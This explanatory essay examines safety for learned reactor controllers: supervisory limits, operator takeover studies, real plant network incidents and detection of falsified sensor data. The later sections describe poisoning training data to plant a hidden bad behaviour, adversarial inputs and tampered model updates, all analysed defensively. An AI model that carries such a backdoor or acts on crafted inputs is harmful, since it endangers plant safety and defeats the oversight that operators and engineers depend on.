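All of these designs depend on accurate measurements of the reactor's state. If the power reading is 10 per cent low, the MIT inequality will level the true power at about 4.4 megawatts instead of 4. A frozen reading is worse. If it sticks at 1 megawatt in the earlier example, the inequality will still give 83 seconds available and 37.5 required, so it will let the rod stay where it is while the true power doubles every 42 seconds. Power will pass 5 megawatts after about 97 seconds. The 20-second period alarm wouldn't respond to a 60-second period, so the safety system would have to trip the reactor.

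The readings can be checked before either the controller or the limit uses them. MIT used three neutron detectors and a gamma-ray detector that estimated power from radioactivity in the cooling water, none of them part of the safety system. Software looked for the largest group of readings that agreed, and could also compare the readings with a calculated value. If these checks didn't settle which readings to use, control went back to the operator.

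Bernard and Lanning report a demanding test of this method at Sandia National Laboratories' Annular Core Research Reactor in December 1987. Power rose from 570 watts to 500 kilowatts in 6.73 seconds. During the rise, one detector reached the top of its range and stuck there while another came into range. The software switched between them and the run ended properly. Without the check, the controller would have kept withdrawing rods to raise the first detector's reading, which was already at its maximum.

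This answers the objection for faults that make the detectors disagree, but not for common-cause faults, because the largest group that agrees can still be wrong. That is a reason to include a detector that works on a different physical principle.

### When the model leaves something out

Some omissions are deliberate and make the limit safer. Temperature feedback usually helps stop a rise in power, but its effect fades as the temperature settles, possibly faster than the rod can compensate. Bernard and colleagues therefore left the rate of temperature feedback out of the inequality, so that the rod has to be able to stop the rise without it.

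The inequality may not be cautious enough if the model omits something harmful, such as a rod being weaker than assumed. At half the assumed strength, the built-in margin is just about enough, and inserting the rod at 2.1 megawatts still levels power off near 4 megawatts. At a tenth of the assumed strength, power passes 4 megawatts after about 40 seconds, when the rod has removed only 8 per cent of the reactivity. Regular measurement is the obvious defence. MIT's licence requires staff to measure the strength of the control devices every year, but they normally rely on estimates after the core's arrangement changes.

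A test at Sandia in July 1989 exposed a subtler omission. With the reactor holding 3 megawatts, the experimenters dropped one of three rods into the core without signaling the controller. This removed about 0.0029 of reactivity. The controller withdrew the other two rods, and power barely dipped. Bernard and Lanning call the result "most impressive", but it worried them because if the lost reactivity had suddenly come back, the withdrawn rods would have left the reactor with far too much. By the formula for a sudden addition of reactivity, power would have jumped by about two thirds in roughly a second, before feedback could reduce it.

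The inequality offers no protection here, because once the controller has compensated for the lost rod, net reactivity is zero and the condition is easily satisfied. A limit of this kind covers only the reactivity that is present, not reactivity that might return. MIT dealt with this by handing control back to the operator after any sudden loss of reactivity, so that a person could find the cause first. This is sensible, but it depends on an operator who is ready to take over.

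### When the backup can't recover

A limit is useful only if something can still bring the reactor back under control when the limit takes effect. The rod in the 1983 test worked perfectly but was in a position where it had no effect. A backup controller that moves only rods can be just as ineffective if the learned controller has changed the boron concentration or coolant flow by more than the rods can offset.

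The designer therefore has to set the limit according to what the backup can do from each state with the equipment working at the time. The MIT inequality accounts for this, because |ρ̇| is the rate at which the rod can change reactivity from its current position. In a larger plant, no short formula will cover every combination of rods, boron, pumps and temperatures. Engineers would have to test whether the backup can recover from the worst states the limit permits, and repeat the tests as the fuel ages. A trip is the last resort, and in most designs it is much faster than any normal rod movement, but each one is a demand on the protection system.

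### When overrides become routine

A limit can also work correctly and still cause trouble by acting too often. Bernard and colleagues describe a crude controller that signals for withdrawal all the way to the target. The supervisory program halts the rod, the period lengthens, the condition is satisfied again, and withdrawal resumes until the next halt. With a decision every second, a badly matched controller and limit could in principle reverse a rod up to 1,800 times each way in an hour. Bernard and Lanning warn that repeated high-speed movement wears out control devices, and that one might fail during a power change.

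Controllers can also behave badly after the limit overrides them. If the limit holds the rod for 30 seconds, a PID controller accumulates error the whole time and then drives the rod harder. If a learned controller was trained without the limit, the override puts it out of distribution, because the reactor no longer responds to its commands as it did in training. This happens when the reactor is already close to the limit.

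Designers have reasonable remedies for most of these problems. They can train the controller with the limit in place, feed it the command the plant actually received, and leave the backup in control for a few minutes after each takeover. If overrides become frequent, they can withdraw the controller altogether.

The number of overrides matters for safety even if none of them disturbs the plant, because the limit might fail each time it is needed. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 times. If a controller needs ten overrides a day, it relies on the limit 3,650 times a year, and the limit fails to stop it about 0.37 times a year. That is not far below the 0.5 demands a year assumed earlier for a whole plant under good conventional control. If a controller needs only one override a month, the same limit fails to stop it about once in 800 years. A plant can't know how often a controller will need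 overriding until somebody has tested it.

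## Simulator studies of operators taking over from failed automation

When the software at MIT's reactor could not determine which readings to use, it returned control to the operator. Operator takeover is probably the most commonly named safeguard for automated plants. For it to work, the operator must notice that something is wrong, understand the state of the plant, have enough time, still have the skill to run the plant by hand, and have a switch or panel that actually takes control from the machine.

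If each of these five conditions holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold 77 per cent of the time (0.95^5). A controller whose errors would otherwise cause ten demands a year on the protection system, the bad case used earlier, would still cause more than two. That is an improvement, but it is over four times the 0.5 a year assumed for a good conventional controller. The conditions also aren't independent, because a stuck detector that misleads the controller can keep the operator from noticing the problem.

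### What 18 studies found about automation failure

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use the term "lumberjack effect" for the worry that better automation makes its own failures worse. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments) by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA", or degree of automation, is how much of a task the machine does.

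The meta-analysis covered 18 studies that varied the degree of automation on a task. Each measured performance while the automation worked, and also either performance when it unexpectedly failed or the participants' situation awareness, meaning how well they knew what was going on. With more automation, people did better at routine work and found it less tiring, but they did worse when the automation failed and had lower situation awareness.

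If this holds in a control room, operators are least able to take over from the automated controllers that do the most. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies tested anyone other than students. In those four, automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel doing a task outside their expertise, and did not change it significantly in the other two. One of those two tested air traffic controllers, whose performance after a failure did not change significantly either.

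These null results are weaker evidence than they look. For each study, the meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. It gave the same rank to two results that did not differ significantly. A score of zero can therefore mean either that there was no effect or that the experiment had too few participants to detect one, and experiments with professionals are usually small.

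### Licensed crews in the Halden simulators

Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of the Halden project in Norway, looked for the effect among reactor operators. Their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) re-examined four older simulator studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something in the plant failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant. A process expert watched them and pressed a button whenever they seemed to lose track of events. The researchers combined this record with performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews. They found 17 probable cases of operators losing track and 127 cases in which operators had not, and concluded that the expected fall in performance had not occurred.

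A 2002 experiment in a French simulator compared three degrees of automation in a computerised operating procedure. Routine work went faster with more automation, but performance after a failure, situation awareness and workload did not change. This result deserves little weight. The statistics suggest there were only six participants. They worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedure, and the slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

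The strongest experiment also dates from 2002, but Jamieson and Skraaning did not publish it in a journal until 2020, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews used a computerised procedure to test a plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and once at each of three higher degrees of automation. The procedure took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small valves that control the relief valves. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line. A separate disturbance and then a reactor trip opened the relief valves again, so the stuck valve kept causing trouble.

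The researchers measured response time, task performance and workload. To measure situation awareness, they asked the operators afterwards how important various plant readings had been, and compared their answers with those of experts. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how the crews handled the failure. But the operators reported more difficulty at higher degrees of automation, as the model predicts.

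### Why the results disagree

Wickens and colleagues object mainly that the valve failed in the Halden experiment, while the procedure system worked as its designers intended. They would have tested a system that suddenly became unavailable or proposed a wrong step. The objection is only partly fair, because automation often fails in practice when it meets a plant fault it can't handle, and the Halden system could not continue past the stuck valve. But operators can notice much more easily that a system has stopped than that it is issuing plausible wrong commands. The Halden experiment did not test wrong commands, which are the greater worry for a learned controller moving rods.

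The measure of situation awareness is also questionable. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. An operator taking over needs to know the actual position. The reported rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence that more automation would help operators take over.

Eight crews is also a small sample. If full automation slowed crews by a minute on average, and the delay had a standard deviation of a minute across crews, an ordinary paired comparison of eight crews would miss the effect about one time in three. In reply to this criticism, the researchers added data from two more scenarios. They calculated that this gave the test 94 per cent power, and they still found no effect on response time or task performance.

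Each crew also met a stuck valve in all four runs, so it could hardly have surprised them by the second. Even so, some crews found the block valve quickly, while others tried less useful remedies or never solved the problem. This suggests the task was hard enough to reveal differences, but variation between crews also makes an effect of automation harder to detect.

Students and licensed operators probably differ. A student has a few hours' practice and little to fall back on when the automation stops, whereas a licensed operator has run the plant by hand many times in training. The NRC uses both groups in its research, drawing on controlled experiments at Halden, records of licensed operators' training sessions, and laboratory work with novices. It regards each source as having its own weaknesses.

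Together, the experiments give good reason to doubt that more automation always makes professional crews worse at handling failures. They don't give similar reassurance about a controller that is itself wrong, because the laboratory studies that tested failing automation mostly used students, and the best study of licensed crews used automation that worked. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) also examined workload and trust when procedures were automated in a simulated nuclear plant. Workload and trust affect a takeover only indirectly, since a relaxed and trusting operator may be slow to notice a fault.

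### Displays that show what the automation is doing

One possible remedy is to show operators more of what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested this in three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of ordinary automatic devices such as controllers, interlocks and protections. In the third, automation carried out operating procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.

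A learned rod controller falls between these cases. A display can show its power target, the rod position it has ordered and the readings it is using, much as for any other controller. But the display can't easily show why the network chose that position. Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" He does not expect designers to explain an AI system's inner workings to its users, though he thinks they might manage to show the reasons behind its conclusions.

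Research outside nuclear power gives mixed support. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that people used automation more accurately when they could see more of its workings, and that letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of the leading American military model for displays that show how automation works. Effects on performance and trust appeared in only some tests, and any gains in situation awareness were small. The tests also implemented the model in different ways, so it is hard to tell whether the model or a particular screen design produced the effects.

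Hiding automation from the operators who must override it can be much worse than showing them too little of it, because they are unlikely to take control promptly from something they do not know is acting. Skraaning and colleagues discuss MCAS, the automatic function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Emails between the developers and the regulator indicate that hiding it from pilots was a deliberate design choice.

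### One takeover, second by second

The scenarios at Halden lasted many minutes, but wrong rod commands can leave operators far less time, as in the earlier example of power rising from 1 to 4 megawatts with a 60-second period. By the rough estimate given there, power grows by about another quarter after the rod starts to go in, so the controller has to start inserting the rod at about 3.2 megawatts to stop at 4.

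Suppose a learned controller does not move the rod, nothing overrules it, and the protection system trips the reactor at 5 megawatts. An alarm sounds when power is 5 per cent above the target. The operator's times in the table are assumptions, and they are fairly quick for someone who has spent hours watching a screen.

| Time after the first wrong command | Event | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The controller should start inserting the rod but holds it still | 3.2 MW |
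| 13 seconds | Last chance to avoid a trip by inserting the rod manually | 4.0 MW |
| 16 seconds | The alarm sounds | 4.2 MW |
| 21 seconds | The operator has noticed the alarm and looked at the power reading | 4.6 MW |
| 27 seconds | The protection system trips the reactor | 5.0 MW |
| 36 seconds | The operator would have worked out that the controller is at fault | – |

For the first 13 seconds, power is still below its target and the power display may look normal. Faster diagnosis would not help much, because the last chance to take over smoothly passes three seconds before the alarm sounds, too early even for an operator who understands everything as soon as it does.

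The operator can still shut the reactor down by pressing the trip button, which requires no diagnosis. Pressing it two seconds after looking at the reading would trip the reactor at 23 seconds, with power at about 4.7 megawatts. The automatic protection system would then not have to act, but the plant would still trip, and the same rods would still have to drop.

An earlier warning changes the result more than a quicker operator does. Under the MIT inequality, rod insertion should begin at 2.1 megawatts in this example. If an alarm sounded then, the operator would have 39 seconds to start inserting the rod and still avoid a trip. An operator who took 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 15 to diagnose the problem and 2 to switch to manual control would start inserting the rod at about 3 megawatts, and power would level off below 4. However, a computer able to give this warning could also insert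 the rod itself, as MIT's did.

Other errors leave the operator plenty of time. If a controller wrongly orders boron dilution late in a fuel cycle, a plant like the one considered earlier takes an hour and a half to lower the concentration by 10 parts per million. An operator could easily stop the dilution, but would first have to notice a slow trend while xenon and power are also changing.

### Too much trust, too little, and skills that fade

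Bye distinguishes a system's trustworthiness, which depends on how well it works, from the trust its users place in it. Operators may rely on a system that gives wrong answers or ignore one that is always right.

Either mistake can be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a learned controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor detects every failure but also raises a false alarm every 100 hours. About 99 per cent of alarms are then false, so operators who wait to see whether the problem clears up will nearly always be right. Operators who take over every time will make about 100 unnecessary takeovers for each necessary one. If each takeover carries a 1 per cent chance of a slip, they introduce roughly one error for every failure they catch. Reducing false alarms therefore probably improves trust more than telling operators to be vigilant.

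Reliable automation also gives operators less practice at taking over. In a plant that runs all year with six crews on rotation, a failure every 10,000 hours means that any one crew meets one about every seven years. Bye doubts that people who have only monitored for years can still step in. He suggests what he calls a wild idea, having a language model give operators good and bad advice at random so that they stay alert. In a working control room, this would deliberately add errors to the plant's information, and operators might learn to ignore good advice too. It makes much more sense in a training simulator, where a wrong decision does no harm.

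Simulators are the natural place to maintain these skills. But nuclear operators train mainly on written procedures, and a controller's odd command may not match any of them. Crews would need to practise with the controller they will supervise, including its wrong commands, and sometimes without being told that the exercise concerns the controller. Plants could measure how long crews take in these exercises and replace the guesses in the table above with the results.

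None of the Halden experiments described here compared training methods or rules for handing over control, so the case for particular methods rests mostly on reasoning and on accidents elsewhere. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) uses aviation examples to set out what a crew should know, including the automation's current state and targets, whether it is nearing a limit, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene.

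An operator taking over a reactor would also need to know what the controller has been compensating for. In the Sandia test described earlier, the controller withdrew two rods to make up for a third that had dropped, and power barely changed. An operator who took over then would have seen a steady power reading even though the reactor was in an abnormal state.

### One operator, several reactors

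Running several small reactors from one control room, the cost-saving idea mentioned earlier, would divide an operator's attention among them. The 2009 Halden experiment varied the staffing across multiple units, but Jamieson and Skraaning report no separate result for staffing. A simple calculation suggests where the limits might be.

Suppose that each reactor needs the operator's attention for ten minutes, on average once every two hours, at random times. With four reactors, the chance that another one needs attention while the operator is busy with the first is 22 per cent. With ten reactors, it is 53 per cent. If each reactor needed attention only once a month, the chance with four would be below one in a thousand, so an owner could argue that reliable automation makes it safe for one operator to run several reactors.

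That argument holds only if the calls are independent. A disturbance on the electricity grid reaches every reactor connected to it, and reactors with the same controller share its faults. The operator would then have to take over four reactors at once, after months with almost nothing to do. The reactors may also differ in power level, fuel age and faults, so the operator would have to work out the state of the plant afresh at each switch. Owners would have to test the arrangement with simultaneous failures, and design each unit to reach a safe state on its own if the operator doesn't respond.

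### Human error and the case for automation

Operators make mistakes too. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, much as in the Halden scenario. Emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the block valve, and part of the core melted.

Automation can prevent some errors of this kind. An automatic protection system, for example, does not depend on a tired person reading a dial correctly within seconds. Skraaning and colleagues describe computerised procedures that keep the operator's place, check that the operator has the correct component, and do the calculations. These should reduce slips, and the 2014 meta-analysis found that automation generally improves routine work. If a plant rejected all new automation because it might fail, its operators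 would keep making the errors they make now.

Whether a learned controller improves matters depends on how many errors it removes and how many it adds. Let h be the demands on the protection system that human errors cause each year under the old arrangement, and h′ the number under the new one. Let c be the yearly number of controller errors serious enough to cause a demand if nobody intervenes, and s the share that operators catch in time. The new arrangement causes fewer demands if

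h′ + c(1 − s) < h.

If automation cuts human-caused demands from 0.3 a year to 0.1, and operators catch 77 per cent of the controller's errors, the controller can make at most about 0.9 serious errors a year before the benefit disappears. If they catch only 20 per cent, perhaps because most of the errors develop in seconds, the limit falls to 0.25. An owner who counts on operators to make up for a poorly tested controller therefore needs to measure s, the share of errors operators catch, with that plant's own crews, for wrong commands as well as for automation that stops.

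## Network failures and attacks on plant control and its data

An operator can take over from a failing controller only if the displays are accurate and the equipment still responds. Both now depend heavily on computer networks. At three American power plants between 2003 and 2008, network problems left operators without a safety display, stopped two reactor pumps and shut down a reactor running at full power. None of these events involved a learned controller, and nothing in the records suggests that anyone targeted the plants.

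### Three network failures at American plants

On 25 January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) got into the network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. NRC's *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) reports that the worm entered the owner's office network through a consultant's private line. The line bypassed the owner's firewall, a filter between its own network and outside ones, which would have blocked the worm. The worm then spread to the plant network and generated so much traffic that the computers could no longer communicate. Operators lost the safety parameter display, which brings the plant's most important readings together, for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

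Control and protection systems and an analogue backup to the display kept working, according to Information Security News. The reactor was not running at the time, according to an NRC press release (NRC, 2003). The NRC judged the event not significant, which was fair in those circumstances, but the same loss during an accident would have mattered much more. The industry introduced these displays after operators misread the state of the plant at Three Mile Island. CBS News, citing an NRC spokesman, reported that operators use both lost systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither is formally classed as safety equipment.

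Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC had also warned plants in February 2002 about outside connections that bypass network protection. The owner's information technology staff dealt with that warning but did not tell the engineers what they had done. After the worm, the owner put a firewall between the office and plant networks, required a record of every outside connection, and set up a process for reviewing and installing patches.

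The failure at Browns Ferry in Alabama affected the reactor directly. Unit 3 is a boiling water reactor, in which two recirculation pumps drive water through the core. Faster flow sweeps out steam bubbles, and the denser water slows neutrons better, so the pumps also control reactivity. On 19 August 2006, both pumps stopped because their controllers had become unresponsive. NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) attributes this to excessive traffic on the plant's internal network. Each device on such a network has to read every broadcast message, and too many messages can make it respond late or lock up. A water purification controller failed at the same moment. The owner never established where the traffic came from, but the supplier of the purification controller indicated that the excess traffic had probably caused that controller to fail.

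The loss of the pumps left the reactor at high power with low flow, a condition in which the core can become unstable. Operators tripped the reactor by hand, as their procedures required. NRC (2007) wrote that all the safety systems performed as designed. The owner disconnected the pump controllers of Units 2 and 3 from the network, then developed firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach such devices.

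The NRC was confident that this was not a cyber attack, because the control network was separate from any network connected outside the plant. That separation is good evidence against an intruder on the internet but weaker evidence against an infected laptop that a technician plugs in, so the NRC's confidence seems a little high for an event whose source nobody found.

The protection system at the Hatch plant in Georgia tripped Unit 2 from full power on 7 March 2008. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reports that an engineer had installed a software update on a business-network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems. The engineer didn't know that the update was designed to synchronize data between the two machines. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. By Krebs's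 account, the safety systems then wrongly interpreted the missing data as a drop in cooling water.

NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) describes an actual loss of feedwater to the reactor and a real fall in its water level, which is more serious than a misreading. The reactor tripped when the level was 3 inches above the gauge's zero point. Emergency pumps started when it reached 35 inches below zero, and the level fell to about 60 inches below before they brought it back up. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so some 90 inches of water still covered it. The notification dates from the day of the event, when the cause of the lost feedwater was still under investigation. If Krebs is right about the update, the reset probably interrupted the feedwater itself, not just a reading of it.

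Flow from one of the emergency pumps, in the high-pressure injection system, oscillated until operators took manual control. NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008) include a finding, dated the same day, that staff had twice failed to remove all the water from this system's oil and that the turbine controls had corroded. The NRC rated the finding as of very low safety significance and did not say whether the corrosion caused the oscillation. Still, the event illustrates the earlier arithmetic about demands, because an update on an office computer apparently created a demand and one of the systems that had to respond was not in perfect condition.

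The company told Krebs that its staff had already found the two-way link during a security review but had not yet dealt with it. Engineers later removed every network connection between the affected servers.

A plant can run into trouble by failing to install an update, as Davis-Besse did, or by installing one, as Hatch did. A plant with a learned controller would face that choice more often, since every retrained model is an update. Krebs also quotes Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, who says that most cyber events in industrial control are accidents, but anything that can happen by accident can probably be caused deliberately, with much worse results.

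### What a learned controller adds

A conventional controller depends on a short program, a few settings and its sensors. A learned controller also depends on the data or simulator used to train it, the file holding its weights, and the suppliers of both. If its owner retrains it, it also needs a way to deliver each new version to the plant. If it runs on computers elsewhere, as in the Purdue test, it needs live data links too. People outside the plant can reach many of these, just as the Davis-Besse worm got in through a consultant's network.

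Someone who tampers with the training data can produce a controller that behaves well almost everywhere and badly in one chosen situation. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find this. If the situation makes up one in a million of the cases from which testers draw at random, a run of 4,603 tests, the number that supported a failure probability of 0.001 in the Sizewell B case, would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. Reading the data is not much help either, because the 48-hour simulator study used about 80,000 examples and nobody would check that many by hand. Owners can instead record where each batch of data came from, restrict who can change it, and retrain from a protected copy if they have doubts. For controllers that learn in a simulator, the simulator's code and settings need the same protection.

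Given false measurements during operation, an intact controller responds correctly to a plant state that doesn't exist. False measurements threaten conventional controllers and human operators just as much, because the displays may show the same false values. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while the displays there showed normal readings. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an attack that caused physical damage while remaining undetected for a long time. Stuxnet did not strike a reactor, but it showed that normal readings don't prove that equipment is running normally. A learned controller usually makes this problem larger because it reads more signals, all of which need protection.

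An input built to mislead a model is different, because every reading may be close to the truth. An engineer would accept the values and a PID controller would respond to them more or less correctly, but the network gives a badly wrong command. A rough calculation shows why a test with random noise can miss this. Suppose a network has 52 inputs, as in the 48-hour study, and a small error ε in any one of them changes the command by wε. If the errors have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical total is

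wε√52 ≈ 7wε.

If an attacker chooses the signs so that every error pushes the command the same way, the total is 52wε, about seven times as large. With only two inputs the ratio is 1.4, which is another reason to use few inputs. Real networks are less regular and may be far more sensitive to some combinations of errors than to others.

Such inputs may be harder to produce in a plant than in a laboratory, because the attacker would have to alter many signals at once and keep them consistent as the reactor responds. Developers can also train a network on deliberately difficult inputs, and a supervisory limit like MIT's still blocks a dangerous command if the limit itself receives true readings.

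A compromised update installs a different controller from the one that passed the tests, so the test evidence doesn't apply to the controller that is running. At Sizewell B, engineers checked that the program in the memory chips matched the source code they had analysed, and an owner could likewise compare the installed weights with the tested ones. But this check can't detect a change made to the model before testing, because both copies would contain it. A reviewer can't find the change by comparing the new model with the previous one either, because legitimate retraining also changes most of the weights.

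### Argonne's attempt to detect false data

Several of these attacks would be much less dangerous if plants could reliably detect false readings. In the most detailed recent test of such detection, at Argonne National Laboratory, Blakely and his colleagues used data from the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, which circulates molten sodium to test components for sodium-cooled reactors.

The researchers recorded the loop for several months and chose the 30 days with the fewest gaps. They selected 214 sensor readings and control settings from 11,899 data points. They then altered copies of the recordings to imitate the effects of various attacks, at five levels of severity from 1 to 100 per cent of a chosen maximum. They did not attack the loop itself, which would have been dangerous because it contained molten sodium. Working on copies also let them know exactly which data were genuine.

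The researchers trained four kinds of detector on normal data. Each gives a suspicion score, and the AUC measures how well those scores separate altered data from normal data. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The averages below appear in both of the team's publications. The ranges come from the fuller one, *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025).

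| Detector | What raises the score | Average AUC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change point | A sudden shift in a signal's statistics | 0.785 | 0.219 to 1.000 |
| Sequence network (LSTM) | Readings that the network predicts badly | 0.636 | 0.568 to 0.823 |
| Dependency | Signals that stop moving together as usual | 0.621 | 0.000 to 0.823 |
| Autoencoder | Readings that the network can't compress and rebuild | 0.580 | 0.091 to 0.920 |

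The share of attacks a detector catches depends on how many false alarms operators will accept, so an AUC of 0.785 does not mean that the detector caught 78.5 per cent of the attacks. If the scores for normal and altered data followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 30 per cent of altered readings at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 11 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. With a reading every 30 seconds, as in the Argonne data, even the lower rate means about 29 false alarms a day. The detector would have many chances to catch an attack that lasted for hours, but neighbouring readings are so similar that those chances are far from independent.

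The alarm thresholds that the team chose would produce many more false alarms. For the two neural networks, they set the threshold at the 85th percentile of scores on normal data, so about 15 per cent of normal readings exceed it. That is about 430 readings a day, though there would be fewer distinct alarms if the flagged readings came in clusters. For the other two detectors they used the 95th percentile, which flags about 144 a day. Blakely and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune these thresholds systematically. The thresholds don't affect the AUC scores, but they would affect how many alarms operators see in a control room.

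In one scenario, the altered readings looked steadier than real ones. The change-point detector responds to variation, so it rated the normal data as more suspicious than the false data, and its AUC fell well below 0.5. Reversing its output would make it useful, but nobody would know in advance to do that. Detectors should therefore treat unusually steady readings as suspicious too. The sequence network performed best in this scenario, with an AUC of 0.689, and the team suggests combining detectors. This should catch more false data, but four detectors that each raise false alarms 1 per cent of the time could together raise them nearly 4 per cent of the time.

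Surprisingly, larger alterations were not much easier to detect in most scenarios, and in two they tended to be harder to detect. The team attributes this to detectors responding abruptly once an attack crosses some threshold, so changes in severity that don't cross it have little effect. Some detectors may also have been responding to traces of how the copies were made rather than to the size of the change, in which case their scores might not carry over to a real attack.

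The two publications also report different experiment sizes (15 scenarios and 300 experiments in one, 12 scenarios and 243 experiments in the other), yet their averages are identical to three decimal places. The ranking of the detectors may well be right, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

Other limits come from the setting. The loop has no nuclear core, so the data contain no neutron or control-rod readings, and the attack scenarios concentrate on the sodium purification system. The scenario with the highest average AUC, 0.739, was an attack on several sites at once, but the sites were virtual ones built from a single loop's data. A reading every 30 seconds may be enough for a slow purification system, but in a reactor with a period of 60 seconds, power grows by 65 per cent between readings. The false data were never fed back into the loop, so no controller acted on them. In a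 real attack, the controller's response would change the plant and its true readings, which could make the attack easier or harder to detect.

Blakely (2026), in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, adds the more basic criticism that earlier work tested detectors on obviously abnormal data. A careful attacker would keep every reading within the range the physics allows, and small errors, none of them suspicious alone, could add up to a large one. He suspects that all the main types of detector are insensitive to this, however well they are tuned. The follow-up experiment uses 134 days of data and ten physical rules, such as limits on temperature and on how fast each sensor's reading can change. It sorts the false data into grades, from data within normal variation to data that break the rules, and Blakely writes that a detector which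 catches only the last grade has no operational value. He also counts 50 separate episodes per test rather than the 3,500 overlapping stretches of data they contain, because counting the stretches would greatly overstate the evidence. In April 2026 his team was still generating the altered data.

Physical laws can also be used to detect faults and attacks. Argonne's PRO-AID program checks whether sensor readings obey conservation of mass and energy. If the readings show 10 kilograms a second entering a pipe that splits into two branches, but only 6 and 3 flowing through the branches, then a sensor is wrong, the pipe is leaking or somebody has altered a value. This method needs no examples of past attacks, and it helps engineers see where to look. It works less well where sensors are sparse, and it may not distinguish a fault from an attack. It also misses false readings that are consistent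 with one another, such as flows of 8, 5 and 3, which balance whatever the true flows are.

A detector with these error rates might be useful for prompting a person to compare instruments. It would be poorly suited to tripping the reactor automatically, since 29 false alarms a day would produce 29 trip demands.

### Defences, and what they cost a remotely run plant

A one-way data link, like the data diode at Purdue, is probably the strongest single defence against an outside intruder. Such a link between the plant and office networks at Davis-Besse would have kept the worm out of the plant. At Hatch, the office computer could still have collected its data, but restarting it could not have reset anything on the plant network. A one-way link would not have helped at Browns Ferry, where the traffic was on the plant's own network. The remedy there was to separate devices inside the plant that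 did not need to share a network.

A one-way link also blocks legitimate commands, so an owner who wants to run several reactors from a distant control room has to allow some traffic in. Purdue's design let outside commands move only a separate rod, weaker than the reactor's own. A power plant could similarly accept only a few kinds of message, such as a requested power level between 50 and 100 per cent, and let equipment on site decide how to move the rods. An intruder could then request an unwanted power level but not withdraw a rod directly. This protects the plant better than encryption alone, which keeps strangers out but doesn't help if the distant control room is compromised.

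The control system also needs updates, which staff can carry in by hand after testing them on an isolated copy of the system. Such a test might well have caught the problem at Hatch if the copy had included the link between the two machines. But testing takes time, and Davis-Besse shows the harm that can come from leaving a known weakness open for six months. A plant can partly avoid this conflict between careful testing and quick patching by separating the controller from software that needs frequent security patches. A small program on a dedicated computer has less to patch than a model that depends on a cloud service, a database and a general-purpose operating system.

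Digital signatures help ensure that the plant installs the version its owner approved. The owner's computer calculates a code from the file and a secret key, and the plant's equipment rejects any file whose code doesn't match. This stops anyone without the key from substituting another model on the way. It doesn't show that the approved model is safe. The Hatch update, for example, was genuine and would presumably have passed any signature check. Signatures also fail if the attacker has the key or altered the model before approval. The signer should therefore sign only after independent tests and keep the key off the network.

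Signatures suit a plant that updates its controller once a year much better than one that updates it weekly. Weekly approvals would tempt staff to treat each one as routine, and a bad model approved in a hurry gets the same valid signature as a good one. Signatures can't protect a controller that keeps learning in service, because its weights no longer match the signed file after the first change. The owner could sign the learning program instead, but that wouldn't reveal what the program had learned from false measurements.

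Independent sensors limit the harm from false data, but they need to be wired directly to the protection system, bypassing the network and software that the controller uses. The low-water trip at Hatch shows the value of protection that still acts when the control system has failed. At Davis-Besse, operators in the plant could still use the analogue backup, but it would not have helped an operator hundreds of miles away who could see only what the network delivered. A remotely run plant therefore needs on-site equipment that compares the independent readings with the networked ones and acts without waiting for a person.

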